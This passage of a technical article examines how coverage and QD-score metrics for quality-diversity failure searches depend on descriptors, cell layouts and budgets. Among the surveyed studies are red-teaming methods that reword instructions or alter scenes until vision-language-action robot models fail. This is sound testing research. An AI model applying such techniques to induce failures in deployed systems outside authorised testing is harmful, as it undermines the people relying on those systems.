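| 4 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 6 | 22% | 1 million |
| 10 | 40% | 10 billion |
| 20 | 63% | 10²⁰ |

A CVT avoids the impossibly large number of cells that many descriptors would otherwise require by making each cell very wide. With two descriptors, 10,000 cells can separate landings that differ by a few per cent of the range, but with ten, two crashes can share a cell even if they differ by a third of the range on one descriptor. Coverage of 50 per cent means 5,000 filled cells in both cases, but each cell covers a much wider variety of landings when there are ten descriptors.

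Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that such wide cells also make it hard for a search to move across the map, as the coarse grids in the previous section did.

### Solutions that crowd into the same cells

*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* shows how severe the crowding can become when CMA-MAE runs on the benchmark with uneven descriptors. The archive had 10,000 cells for both two and ten descriptors. At first, many of the 540 solutions in each iteration landed in separate cells, but with ten descriptors they eventually landed in only about 30 cells, an average of 18 solutions per cell.

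As on the coarse grids of the previous section, solutions in the same cell share a threshold, so CMA-MAE has little information about where to search next. Discount Model Search (DMS), which the paper proposes, replaces the stored thresholds with a neural network that estimates a threshold for any point in the descriptor space. The estimate can vary within a cell, so it can guide the search among solutions that share one. The archive still consists of cells, and the scores still depend on them.

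The table shows average coverage over 20 runs on the sphere version of the benchmark. Every archive had 10,000 cells, arranged as a grid for two descriptors and as a CVT for the others.

| Descriptors | DMS | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites (line) | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 9% | 66% | 36% |
| 50 | 87% | 24% | 56% | 41% |

With ten descriptors, CMA-MAE left 93 per cent of the cells empty, but DMS filled 89 per cent of the same cells. Most of the empty cells were therefore reachable, and CMA-MAE had stopped finding new ones. In a failure search, a tester who saw only the CMA-MAE result might wrongly conclude that the agent could not produce the behaviours in the empty cells.

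Coverage by plain MAP-Elites fell from 51 per cent with two descriptors to 2 per cent with ten, then rose to 41 per cent with 50. The benchmark splits 100 numbers into equal groups and adds up each group to get a descriptor, so each descriptor is the sum of 50 numbers when there are two descriptors, ten when there are ten and two when there are 50. Sums of fewer numbers cluster less around the middle, which probably explains much of the recovery. CMA-MAE ranked above plain MAP-Elites with two and ten descriptors but below it with 20 and 50.

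### What the tester has to choose

dignea's *cvt archive*, Python code for this kind of archive, takes the number of centres, the range of each axis, the number of random points and a random seed. A user can also supply the points. Each of these settings can change the scores.

The seed matters because the same space usually has several valid tessellations. For example, a square with sides of length 1 can be split into left and right halves, with centres at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5), or into top and bottom halves, with centres at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.75). Both divisions are centroidal, and k-means may converge to either, depending on where it starts. If a search finds a failure of severity 9 at (0.25, 0.2) and one of severity 6 at (0.25, 0.8), the two share a cell in the left and right division, so coverage is 50 per cent and the QD-score is 9. In the top and bottom division they fall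 in separate cells, so coverage is 100 per cent and the QD-score is 15. Such differences should partly cancel out when thousands of failures are spread over many cells, but a reliable agent may have only a dozen failures.

The random points determine which behaviours the map includes. In the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues could not choose a path's 500 positions independently, because most of the resulting paths would have required the robot to jump across the arena. They drew each position within the distance the robot could have travelled, so that the centres resembled possible paths. Without this restriction, many cells would have been unreachable, which would have lowered coverage. K-means also places more centres where the points are dense, so cells are nearly equal in size only if the points are evenly spread.

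Voronoi cells at the edge of the map have no outer border. A crash far outside the sampled region still has a nearest centre, so it goes into an edge cell, much as it would on a grid with clipping. Vassiliades and colleagues advise against a fixed CVT if nobody knows the limits of the space in advance. They suggest recalculating the centres as the search expands the map, but each recalculation reassigns the archive's contents to new cells and can change its QD-score and coverage.

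The scale of each axis affects which centre is nearest. Suppose a lander's position runs from 0 to 1, its speed runs from 0 to 10, and the archive has 1,000 cells. Without rescaling, the cells are about 0.1 wide in both directions, so they divide position into about ten steps and speed into about 100. If the tester first rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, each has about 32 steps. Recording speed in different units can therefore change the QD-score and coverage of a CVT archive, whereas a grid is unaffected as long as the tester converts its limits too.

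The tester also chooses how to measure distance. Vassiliades and colleagues compared straight-line distance with a formula that may distinguish near from far points better in many dimensions. They found no significant difference in how the controllers performed in the test mazes or with a leg missing. Those tests measured the robots' performance, so they do not show whether coverage or QD-score would change.

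Centres can also come from a collection of examples. In one task in the Discount Model Search paper, each solution arranges 30 triangles into a small picture, and each of 1,000 real images serves as a centre. With the same settings, the line variant of MAP-Elites covered 98.9 per cent of the cells when the images were handwritten digits and 56.7 per cent when they were items of clothing. A failure search could use recorded accidents as centres. Its coverage would then be the share of those accidents that were the nearest match for at least one simulated case, even if that case did not closely resemble the accident.

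### Compared with a grid

A CVT keeps the number of cells, which is the denominator of coverage, manageable when there are many descriptors, and it keeps the cells roughly equal in volume. With two or three descriptors it has little advantage, since a grid can do both. In the maze, the grid and the CVT had almost the same coverage when the descriptor was the final position.

The cells of a CVT are harder to interpret than grid cells. A grid cell might represent fast landings to the left of the pad, which a developer can investigate directly. A Voronoi cell represents whatever lies nearest to a particular list of numbers, so the developer has to look at the stored case to understand the cell.

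The cells of a CVT with 10,000 centres don't generally fit inside the cells of one with 1,000, so the earlier limits on how scores can change when every cell is split don't apply. A tester who wants nested maps can build each coarse cell by merging whole fine cells.

Anyone can rebuild a regular grid from the limits and the number of intervals on each axis. To recompute a CVT score, a reader needs the centres, the axis scaling and the distance formula. With ten descriptors, 10,000 centres take 100,000 numbers, which fit in a small file. The seed alone may not be enough, because another version of the software could produce different centres from it. The Discount Model Search experiments used one set of centres for all the runs and algorithms on each task, which makes the comparisons within a task fair. The experiments don't show how much the scores would change with another set.

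## How agent-testing studies have counted failures

Testers must choose the descriptor, cells, budget and fitness before they can report a score for an agent. Five studies from 2020 to 2026 made these choices differently, and no two used the same map. One counted the cells that held a failure, two counted the cells that held any test case, and two reported no coverage.

### More failing cells, but closer crashes

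Mazouni and colleagues tested three trained agents: the lander from the first section, a two-legged robot that walks over obstacles, and a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a grid of streets. For all three, they used a budget of 5,000 tests, 50 by 50 cells, and the negated reward as the fitness.

The study compared MAP-Elites with three other methods. Random testing was the baseline. Novelty Search looks for new behaviour and ignores fitness. MDPFuzz, a tool for testing such agents, favours test cases that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. The table shows the differences from random testing, using medians over ten runs.

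| Agent | Search | Failures found | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 189% more |
| Lander | Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 138% more |
| Lander | MDPFuzz | about the same | no significant difference |
| Walker | MAP-Elites | 30% more | no significant difference |
| Walker | Novelty Search | 56% more | no significant difference |
| Walker | MDPFuzz | 17% more | no significant difference |
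| Taxi | MAP-Elites | up to 12% more | no significant difference |
| Taxi | Novelty Search | 23% fewer | no significant difference |
| Taxi | MDPFuzz | 27% fewer | no significant difference |

On the lander, MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many failures as random testing, in about 2.9 times as many cells. The number of cells per failure was therefore about the same, so most of the extra variety probably came from finding more failures. On the walker, MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more failures without a clear gain in failing cells, so the extra failures mostly shared cells with others.

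Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the failing runs ended. For each one, they averaged the distances from the simulator's final state to the three nearest final states of other failing runs. On the lander, these average distances were up to 30 per cent shorter for the QD searches than for random testing.

Both results can hold because the descriptor records the first touchdown and the final state records the end of the run. After touching down in different places, craft probably often struck the same edge of the terrain. MDPFuzz had the opposite result, with final states about 10 per cent further apart but far fewer failing cells than MAP-Elites.

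Part of the 30 per cent drop may also come from the number of failures, because points in a fixed region lie closer together when there are more of them. If the failures were spread evenly, tripling their number would shorten the distances between neighbours by about 31 per cent in a three-dimensional region and about 17 per cent in a six-dimensional one. A tester could remove this effect by drawing the same number of failures from each search before measuring the distances.

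A gain of 189 per cent doesn't give the failure coverage. It could mean an increase from 10 failing cells to 29, about 1 per cent of the map, or from 200 to 578, about 23 per cent. The paper plots the cell counts as curves, so readers have to estimate them from a graph. To reuse the map, they would also need the limits of both axes.

### One walker on four maps

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the walker tests with four pairs of descriptors. The first pair was the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body. The other pairs used measures such as the force on its joints, the movement of its hips and how often both feet left the ground. They kept the agent, the kinds of obstacle and the budget the same.

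MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair, but its lead ranged from 11.5 to 30 per cent. Novelty Search's results varied more, from about 20 per cent fewer failures than random testing to 90 per cent more. It would have ranked below random testing if only the second pair had been used, and as the best method in the comparison if only the third had been used.

These figures are counts of failures, not cells, so re-binning can't explain the differences. Apart from chance variation between runs, the descriptors must have changed what the searches found. According to Mazouni and colleagues, MAP-Elites was steadier because it relies mostly on fitness, while Novelty Search relies on the descriptors alone.

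The searches all found a similar number of failing cells on each map, although MDPFuzz found about 10 per cent fewer. MAP-Elites filled about 8 per cent more cells than random testing on two maps and about the same number on the other two. The spread of the final states hardly depended on the descriptors.

All these tests fixed the randomness in the simulator. In a later article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues also tested agents whose runs vary, and used that variation to define descriptors that don't depend on the task.

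### Cells that successes can fill

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a system that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot guesses which bottle the person wants and moves towards it. The system is a planning algorithm rather than a trained network, but its failures can be counted the same way as a trained network's.

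Each test case set the positions of two or three bottles and added five sideways disturbances to a simulated user's path. The fitness was the time the arm took to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The first descriptor was the distance from that bottle to the nearest other one. The second was either the size of the disturbances or the user's "rationality", an estimate of how directly the person steered. The maps had 25 by 100 cells for disturbance size and 25 by 101 for rationality.

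Each search ran 10,000 tests, five times on each map. The comparison included CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that looks for the single slowest scenario. The last column in the table is calculated from the published averages.

| Map | Search | Visit coverage | QD-score | Mean seconds per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality, two bottles | Random | 22.3% | 3,464 | 6.2 |
| | CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | 7.3 |
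| | MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | 6.4 |
| Disturbance, two bottles | Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 |
| | CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 |
| | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 |
| Disturbance, three bottles | Random | 41.9% | 7,586 | 7.2 |
| | CMA-ES | 34.5% | 7,265 | 8.4 |
| | MAP-Elites | 57.4% | 11,204 | 7.8 |

This is visit coverage, because a run that succeeds in six seconds fills a cell just as a time-out does. The successful run adds 6 to the QD-score, and a time-out adds 10. On the second map, MAP-Elites filled 1,575 of the 2,500 cells on average. Given its QD-score, at most 1,121 of those cells can have held time-outs, so failure coverage was at most 45 per cent. The QD-score and the number of filled cells set no lower limit, since both would be the same if every run had succeeded in about seven seconds. The published maps show many time-outs, but computing failure coverage requires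 an exact count.

The borders of these maps also matter. Two bottles can't overlap, so some cells for very short distances can't be filled. Rationality has no natural upper limit, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis report that elites clustered at the highest value on the map.

Failures in distant cells can have the same cause. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe two failures of a robot arm that a simulated user was steering toward a bottle. In one, the user steered badly and the arm went to the wrong bottle. In the other, the user steered almost perfectly, but one bottle stood behind the other and the arm stopped at the nearer one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced both failures partly to a rule that lowered the cost of moving when the arm was close to any bottle. When they removed that rule, the arm reached the right bottle in both cases. Counting cells would give two kinds of failure, although one change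 fixed both.

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller map, with eight cells. The study tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Its method, Q-DIG, rewords the instruction until the robot fails. Each cell represents one style of wording, such as step-by-step instructions, and a language model assigns each instruction to a style.

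The fitness is the variance of the robot's successes and failures over repeated runs. It is highest when the robot fails half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it to find instructions that are difficult but still within the robot's ability.

Because each run is slow, the budget was only three to twelve rounds of ten instructions. The study compared its method with two others on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) shows a language model earlier instructions that made the robot fail and asks for new ones. Rephrase asks only for rewordings of the original instruction.

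| Benchmark | Rephrase | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 36.3% | 32.5% | 97.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 38.8% | 32.5% | 91.3% |

These figures are also visit coverage, because an instruction fills a cell whether or not the robot fails. With eight cells, 97.2 per cent means an average of about 7.8 styles covered, and 32.5 per cent means 2.6.

Q-DIG has an advantage on this map because it is the only one of the three methods that targets the eight styles. Five of the styles came from earlier work, and Srikanth and colleagues added three after looking at instructions that caused failures. A measure based on overlapping words, which doesn't use the styles, showed hardly any difference between the methods. On LIBERO it was 0.963 for Rephrase, 0.951 for ERT and 0.947 for Q-DIG, with higher values meaning more varied wording.

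Higher coverage also didn't reliably produce better training data. Srikanth and colleagues retrained robot models on each method's instructions and tested them on original and unseen reworded instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate was 87.3 per cent after training with ERT's instructions and 82.1 per cent with Q-DIG's. GR00T N1.6's average was 36.8 per cent with ERT's instructions and 49.4 per cent with Q-DIG's.

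### Averages and counts in place of coverage

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) report no coverage in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They used their method, MADRID, to look for weaknesses in TiZero, then the leading agent for a simulated eleven-a-side football game. A test case sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. The descriptor is the ball's position, with the pitch divided into 160 cells.

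The fitness is an estimate of regret. From each starting position, a second policy plays against TiZero, and then TiZero plays against itself. A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. The regret is the second policy's result minus TiZero's result against itself, averaged over four repetitions, so it lies between −2 and 2.

Different mistakes can produce the same regret. If the other policy scores and TiZero does not, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If the other policy neither scores nor concedes but TiZero concedes a goal, the regret is 0 − (−1), which is also 1.

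Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 of these reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. Each has its own set of 160 cells, for a total of 8,160. A single weakness can therefore fill many cells. For example, TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, and this mistake could appear in cells for many ball positions and reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues describe 11 examples of weaknesses, which they found by watching the games with the highest regret.

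Coverage would be a poor measure of TiZero's behavior here, because the tester places the ball. A search can fill all 160 cells by putting the ball in each part of the pitch, whatever TiZero does next. In the lander study, by contrast, a cell stays empty unless the agent lands in the way that defines the cell.

The main result is the mean regret over the 160 cells. If every cell is filled and the offset is zero, this equals the QD-score divided by 160, so a mean regret of 0.5 would mean a QD-score of 80. But the settings list an offset of −2, so a QD-score calculated with them would include 2 for every cell where TiZero did exactly as well as the reference policy.

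The mean also depends on the reference policies. Regret was generally higher against later versions of TiZero than against earlier ones, so adding early versions would lower the mean and adding late ones would raise it, even though TiZero itself hadn't changed.

Samvelyan and colleagues also report that a reference policy did better than TiZero in around 90 per cent of the situations that MADRID generated, and that the reference policies scored about 70 per cent of the time. The first figure comes closest to failure coverage, but calculating coverage would also require the number of ball positions with positive regret for each reference policy. The search budget is unclear too, because each search ran for 5,000 steps but the settings don't include the number of situations tested per step.

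Q-DEG, the method in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, keeps the instruction fixed and changes the robot's surroundings. It varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, as well as some colours. The study tested three vision-language-action models on ten pick-and-place tasks.

Q-DEG takes its descriptor from inside the model. At the start of a run, it records the activity in the layer just before the one that chooses the robot's actions, which gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. It reduces these to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The two directions account for about half of the variation. Q-DEG then divides the resulting plane into a 100 by 100 grid of cells.

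The study fits the analysis separately for each task, using 32 sample environments. The three models also produce different internal numbers, so a cell on one model's map has no counterpart on another's, even within this study. A reader would need the fitted directions and the limits of the grid to reconstruct a map.

Q-DEG runs the robot four times in each environment and uses the failure rate as the fitness. If all four runs fail, however, it sets the fitness to 0, because retraining requires some successful runs. An environment where the robot fails all four runs therefore gets the same fitness as one where it succeeds in all four. The other possible values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a filled cell can add at most 0.75 to the QD-score.

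One of the comparison searches, which drew environments uniformly from the whole permitted range, shows how much this rule matters. In most of those environments, the robots failed every run. For the weakest model, π0-FAST, the search found no environments with both successes and failures, so its score would be 0. If the fitness had been the plain failure rate, it would have scored close to 1 for every cell it filled. A tester who wants training data may prefer the score under this rule, but one who wants to know how often the robot fails needs the failure rate. Chance also affects the result, since a robot that fails nine times in ten would fail all four runs about 66 per cent of the time.

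Each search had 3,200 runs, enough to test 800 environments four times each. Those environments could fill at most 8 per cent of a 10,000-cell map. But each of the ten tasks has its own map, and the paper doesn't say how the runs were divided among them. If they were divided equally, each task would get 80 environments, which could fill at most 0.8 per cent of its map. Coverage that low would mostly reflect the number of tests, as the occupancy formula showed.

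The paper instead reports how many environments had mixed results, meaning the robot failed in some runs and succeeded in others. It also reports the average difference between the opening camera images, after DINOv2, an image-recognition network, converts them into lists of numbers. Q-DEG found more environments with mixed results than plain CMA-ES for the strongest model, π0.5, and about as many for the other two. Its images were more varied for all three models.

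### An attempt to rank two studies

Only two of the five studies report coverage as a percentage. Q-DIG reached 97.2 per cent on LIBERO, and MAP-Elites reached 63.0 per cent in the joystick study with disturbances and two bottles. Q-DIG may seem to have searched its map more thoroughly.

The comparison passes the first check because both figures are visit coverage. The test budgets differ, but not greatly relative to the number of cells. Q-DIG tested about 60 instructions for eight cells, or 7.5 per cell, while the joystick study ran four tests per cell.

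The number of cells is a bigger problem. If a reader merges the joystick map into eight strips of 12 or 13 columns each, a run that filled 1,575 of the original 2,500 cells must fill at least five strips and could fill all eight. Its coverage on the merged map is therefore between 62.5 and 100 per cent. Q-DIG's 97.2 per cent lies inside that range, so either search could be ahead, and a reader would need the stored archives to tell which.

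The final problem with the ranking is that the two maps use different descriptors. Even with eight cells on each map, one divides test cases by the size of a steering error and the other by writing style. No set of cells can sort both kinds of test case, because a joystick scenario has no instruction to classify and a reworded instruction has no steering error to measure. Releasing the archives therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

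Having the same number of cells doesn't make two studies' scores comparable. The lander map and two of the joystick maps each have 2,500 cells, but the lander map shows where and how fast a craft touches down, while the other two show how a person steers and where the bottles stand. Testing the same agent doesn't make scores comparable either. Q-DIG and Q-DEG both tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, but Q-DIG changed the instructions and Q-DEG changed the surroundings.

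Coverage can be hard to compare even within one study if the maps differ. MAP-Elites covered 62.8 per cent of the joystick map with rationality and 63.0 per cent of the one with disturbances and two bottles. Random testing covered 22.3 per cent of the first and 48.4 per cent of the second. The first map was evidently much harder to fill by chance, even though MAP-Elites covered nearly the same share of both.

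### Comparisons within one map

Researchers can use the scores to rank searches on a map if every search has the same map, budget and fitness. In the joystick study, MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score on all three maps, and its lead was statistically significant in every comparison. Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted the results of random testing and CMA-ES into the same cells, although neither method uses cells to search.

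The number of cells that no search can fill is unknown, but it doesn't affect this ranking. On the second map, MAP-Elites filled 1,575 cells, random testing 1,210 and CMA-ES about 973. If only 2,000 cells were reachable and coverage were measured against those, all three coverage figures would rise by a quarter, but their order and ratios would stay the same.

CMA-ES had the highest mean time per filled cell on every map, as expected of a method that searches for the slowest scenario. MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score because it filled far more cells. A tester who wanted only the worst case might still choose CMA-ES.

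The ranking of the search methods can differ between maps. CMA-ES covered slightly more of the rationality map than random testing did, but less of both disturbance maps. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that the effect of the search method depended significantly on the map. Their evidence that MAP-Elites beats the other two methods is stronger because the result held on all three maps, although two of the maps use the same descriptors.

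Every method must also have the same budget. Srikanth and colleagues gave ERT and Q-DIG the same number of rounds, but they describe Rephrase as a single request for ten rewordings. Q-DIG's comparison with ERT is therefore clearer than its comparison with Rephrase. The comparison with ERT supports the claim that Q-DIG produces more of the eight chosen styles, which is useful if a developer cares about those styles.

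The table lists the choices each study made and what a reader would still need to compare its results with those of another study on a suitable map.

| Study | Agent tested | Descriptor | Cells | Budget | Fitness | What it reports | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazouni and colleagues | Simulated lander, walker and taxi | Two measures of behaviour, such as touchdown position and speed | 50 by 50 | 5,000 tests | Negative of total reward | Failures, filled cells and failing cells relative to random testing; distances between final states | Exact cell counts; limits of the axes |
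| Samvelyan and colleagues | TiZero, a football agent | Starting position of the ball | 160 for each of 51 reference policies | 5,000 steps; four repetitions per situation | Estimated regret, from −2 to 2 | Mean regret; rate of goals against TiZero | Number of positions with positive regret; number of situations tested |
| Q-DEG | Three vision-language-action models | Two principal components of the model's internal activity | 100 by 100 for each task | 3,200 runs, four per environment | Failure rate, but 0 if every run fails | Number of environments with mixed results; distances between images | Number of filled cells; always-failing environments; budget for each task; fitted components and grid limits |
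| Fontaine and Nikolaidis | Joystick assistance for a robot arm | Distance between bottles, with the user's disturbances or rationality | 25 by 100 or 25 by 101 | 10,000 tests | Seconds to reach the bottle, up to 10 | Visit coverage of 57.4 to 63.0% and QD-scores of 10,128 to 11,216 for MAP-Elites | Number of cells with a time-out |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Vision-language-action models given reworded instructions | Style of wording, as judged by a language model | 8 | 3 to 12 rounds of ten instructions | Variance of success and failure | Visit coverage of 97.2% and 91.3% for Q-DIG | Number of styles with a failure |

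## Common grids and measures without cells

If two searches used the same descriptor but different cells, a tester can sort both sets of results into one common set of cells and compare them. Searches that have no cells can be given a QD-score in the same way. Other researchers have tried using distances on the map instead of cells. With any of these methods, the tester still has to make a choice that can change the ranking.

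### Scoring on a separate grid

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that keeps a fixed number of solutions and has no cells. For each solution, the search averages the distances on the map to the few nearest fitter solutions. It removes solutions with a short average distance. In a failure search, a mild failure would therefore survive only if it differed from the more severe ones.

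To compare this search with MAP-Elites, they sorted each method's current solutions into cells with randomly placed centres and kept the best one in each cell. They emptied the cells before every measurement, so the scores cover only the solutions a method has at that moment. Someone testing for failures may prefer to keep earlier solutions in the cells, because a crash is still a fault in the agent even if the search has since discarded the case.

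MAP-Elites searched with one random set of cells and was scored on another. This matters because an archive scores best on its own cells. Suppose MAP-Elites has filled all 1,000 cells of its search grid, for a coverage of 100 per cent. If each case were equally likely to land in any of 1,000 other cells, independently of the others, the same cases would fill only about 63 per cent of them. Real elites are spread more regularly, so the loss should be smaller. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also scored an "optimistic" MAP-Elites on its own search cells, as an upper limit for grid-based methods.

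When scored on the separate cells, Dominated Novelty Search significantly outperformed ordinary MAP-Elites in two of three tasks with walking robots, and the two methods had close scores in the third. The tester still has to choose the number of scoring cells and the limits of the map.

A common grid is essential when each search learns its own descriptor. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) studies AURORA, a search in which a neural network compresses a robot's sensor data into a short descriptor. The network keeps training during the search, so the same descriptor values can mean different things in different runs. Grillotti and Cully therefore scored every method on a hand-made 40-by-40 grid of final positions. They reported coverage and "grid mean fitness", the best solution's fitness in each filled cell, averaged over those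 cells.

On this map, AURORA covered nearly as much as a search that used the final position as its descriptor. For a six-legged robot, they also made a map of the body's final tilt, with 16 by 16 cells. There AURORA covered significantly more than the position-based search when its learned descriptor had more than two numbers. Some runs found ways to roll the robot onto its back. Even when all methods are compared on the same grid, the descriptor chosen for that grid can decide which method looks more varied.

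Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, dealt with unreachable cells when they scored searches for varied poses of a robot arm. They calculated a million poses the arm could take and grouped them by k-means to get cells centred on feasible poses. A tester of a learned agent has no formula for calculating what the agent can do and would have to use poses or landings from sample runs, which may miss rare behaviour.

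*DeepHyperion* (2021) uses a common map to compare its testing tool with two others, DeepJanus and DLFuzz. The tool generates tests for a program that recognises handwritten digits and for a simulated self-driving car. The comparison used the same computers, time budget and number of cells per feature for each tool. DeepHyperion and DeepJanus also represent test inputs in the same way, so the features mean the same thing for both.

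Maps with equal numbers of cells are comparable only if their axes also have the same limits. One solution is to run each axis from the lowest to the highest value that any tool reached. But if a later tool reaches a value outside that range, the cells get wider and every earlier score may change.

Separate studies can also use the same cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 512 Voronoi cells for two of its benchmarks and 1,024 for a third, following an earlier paper by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis. The coverage figures are strictly comparable only if the cells also have the same centres.

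### What saved elites can show

A tester who has only the saved elites can merge their cells exactly but, as explained earlier, can't split them.

Suppose a descriptor runs from 0 to 1 and a search finds failures of severity 9 at 0.2, 6 at 0.4 and 7 at 0.8. Its archive has two equal cells, so it keeps the 9 and the 7.

| Scoring cells | QD-score, all failures | QD-score, elites only | Coverage, all failures | Coverage, elites only |
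|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 22 | 16 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 22 | 16 | 75% | 50% |

If no severity is negative, the elites give a lower limit on both scores for any new set of cells.

Two archives of different sizes can share an exact common grid if their axes have the same limits and some of their inner borders coincide. The borders of a 50 by 50 grid and a 40 by 40 grid coincide at every tenth of each axis, so both merge exactly into a 10 by 10 grid. A 50 by 50 grid and a 49 by 49 grid share only their outer borders, so the only grid both merge into exactly is a single cell.

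### Continuous QD score

Kent and colleagues' Continuous QD score (CQD) measures how well an archive answers many requests for solutions with particular descriptor values, where the user may accept a near match. In failure search, a developer might ask for the worst that happens when the lander comes down fast on the left.

For one target, each stored case has the value:

- fitness ÷ (highest fitness − lowest fitness) − θ × distance to target ÷ greatest possible distance

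The weight θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a mismatch matters. To calculate the score, a tester:

1. draws random targets on the map and picks several weights;
2. finds the stored case with the highest value for each pair of target and weight;
3. adds up or averages those values.

Suppose severities run from 0 to 1. One failure of severity 0.6 lies exactly at the target, and another of severity 0.9 lies 0.4 of the greatest distance away. With a weight of 0.5, the distant failure scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, but with a weight of 1 the exact match does, 0.6 to 0.5.

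Kent and colleagues tried the score on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem, with six inputs and two descriptors. They drew 100 targets per run and used ten weights. Sobol sampling spreads its tests evenly over the inputs without learning from the results, while BOP-Elites builds a statistical model of the problem to choose each test.

| Method | Evaluations | Average CQD | Standard error |
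|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 90,000 | 0.792 | 0.001 |
| BOP-Elites | 700 | 0.792 | 0.001 |
| Sobol sampling | 90,000 | 0.606 | 0.011 |

BOP-Elites matched MAP-Elites with less than 1 per cent of the evaluations. Cells still affected the comparison of MAP-Elites with Sobol sampling, however. Kent and colleagues stored both methods' results in a MAP-Elites archive and looked for the best match there, so a case that had been displaced from its cell could not be returned for any request.

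The score avoids two problems with the ordinary QD-score. Storing another case can never lower it, even if that case has a negative fitness, because only the best match counts. And if the fitness range in the formula stays fixed, adding a constant to every fitness value raises all archives' averages equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

But a single severe failure can score very well. On a square map with evenly spread targets and weights, where weights and severities both run from 0 to 1, one failure of severity 1 in the middle has an average CQD of about 0.86. Tool B from the earlier grid example, which found a failure of severity 0.9 in each quarter of the map, averages only 0.83. If the weights run from 0 to 2 instead, Tool B leads by 0.76 to 0.73. Whether one extreme failure beats four slightly milder ones depends on the weights the tester chooses.

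Widening the fitness range affects the ranking in the same way as raising the weights, because it shrinks the differences in fitness but not the distances. Comparisons therefore need a fixed range, but when the true limits are unknown, Kent and colleagues suggest taking the range from the results of all the compared methods.

They also propose a version with a fixed tolerance. Each target scores the full fitness of a stored case that lies within the tolerance, or zero if there is none. The table shows the scores for Tools A and B under this version, with targets spread evenly over the map. Tool A found nine failures of severity 0.6, all in one quarter of the map.

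| Tolerance, as a share of the map's width | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| 15% | 0.186 | 0.254 |
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.707 |

Tool A leads at small tolerances and Tool B at large ones, much as the two tools changed places when the cells grew.

A third version avoids choosing a single tolerance. For each target, it plots the stored cases by severity and closeness and measures the area under the best trade-offs, called the hypervolume. If fitness is on the same scale in both, this area equals the average of the fixed-tolerance score over all tolerances from zero to the greatest distance on the map. Very wide tolerances therefore count as much as narrow ones, which favours archives with one extreme failure. On the Rosenbrock problem, the scores were 0.843 for MAP-Elites, 0.842 for BOP-Elites and 0.648 for Sobol sampling, almost the same as with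 the first version.

### Soft QD Score

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compare each solution to a lamp that lights the map around it. The light is as bright as the solution's fitness at its own position and fades with distance. At any point b on the map, only the brightest light counts:

- brightness at b = the largest value of fᵢ × exp(−dᵢ² ÷ 2σ²)

Here fᵢ is the fitness of solution i, which must not be negative, and dᵢ is its distance from b. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a solution's effect fades with distance. The Soft QD Score is the integral of this formula over the map.

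Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that adding a solution or raising its fitness never lowers the score, and that a new solution adds no more to a collection than to a smaller one contained in it. A developer who has time to inspect only 20 failures out of thousands can therefore repeatedly pick the failure that raises the score most, and be certain to reach at least 63 per cent of the best score possible with 20.

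To compare scores across kernel widths, one can divide each score by the score that a single solution of fitness 1 would have alone, which is (2πσ²)^(d/2) on an unbounded map with d dimensions. As the kernel narrows, the scaled score approaches the sum of the fitness values, provided that no two solutions have the same descriptor. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that this sum equals the QD-score on a grid fine enough to give every solution its own cell. When the kernel is much wider than the distances between solutions, the scaled score approaches the highest fitness, which is the QD-score on a one-cell map.

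The table shows scaled scores for Tools A and B, and for two crashes of severity 6 a tenth of the map's width apart. The scores don't account for the edges of the map.

| Kernel width, as a share of the map's width | Two crashes | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 10.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

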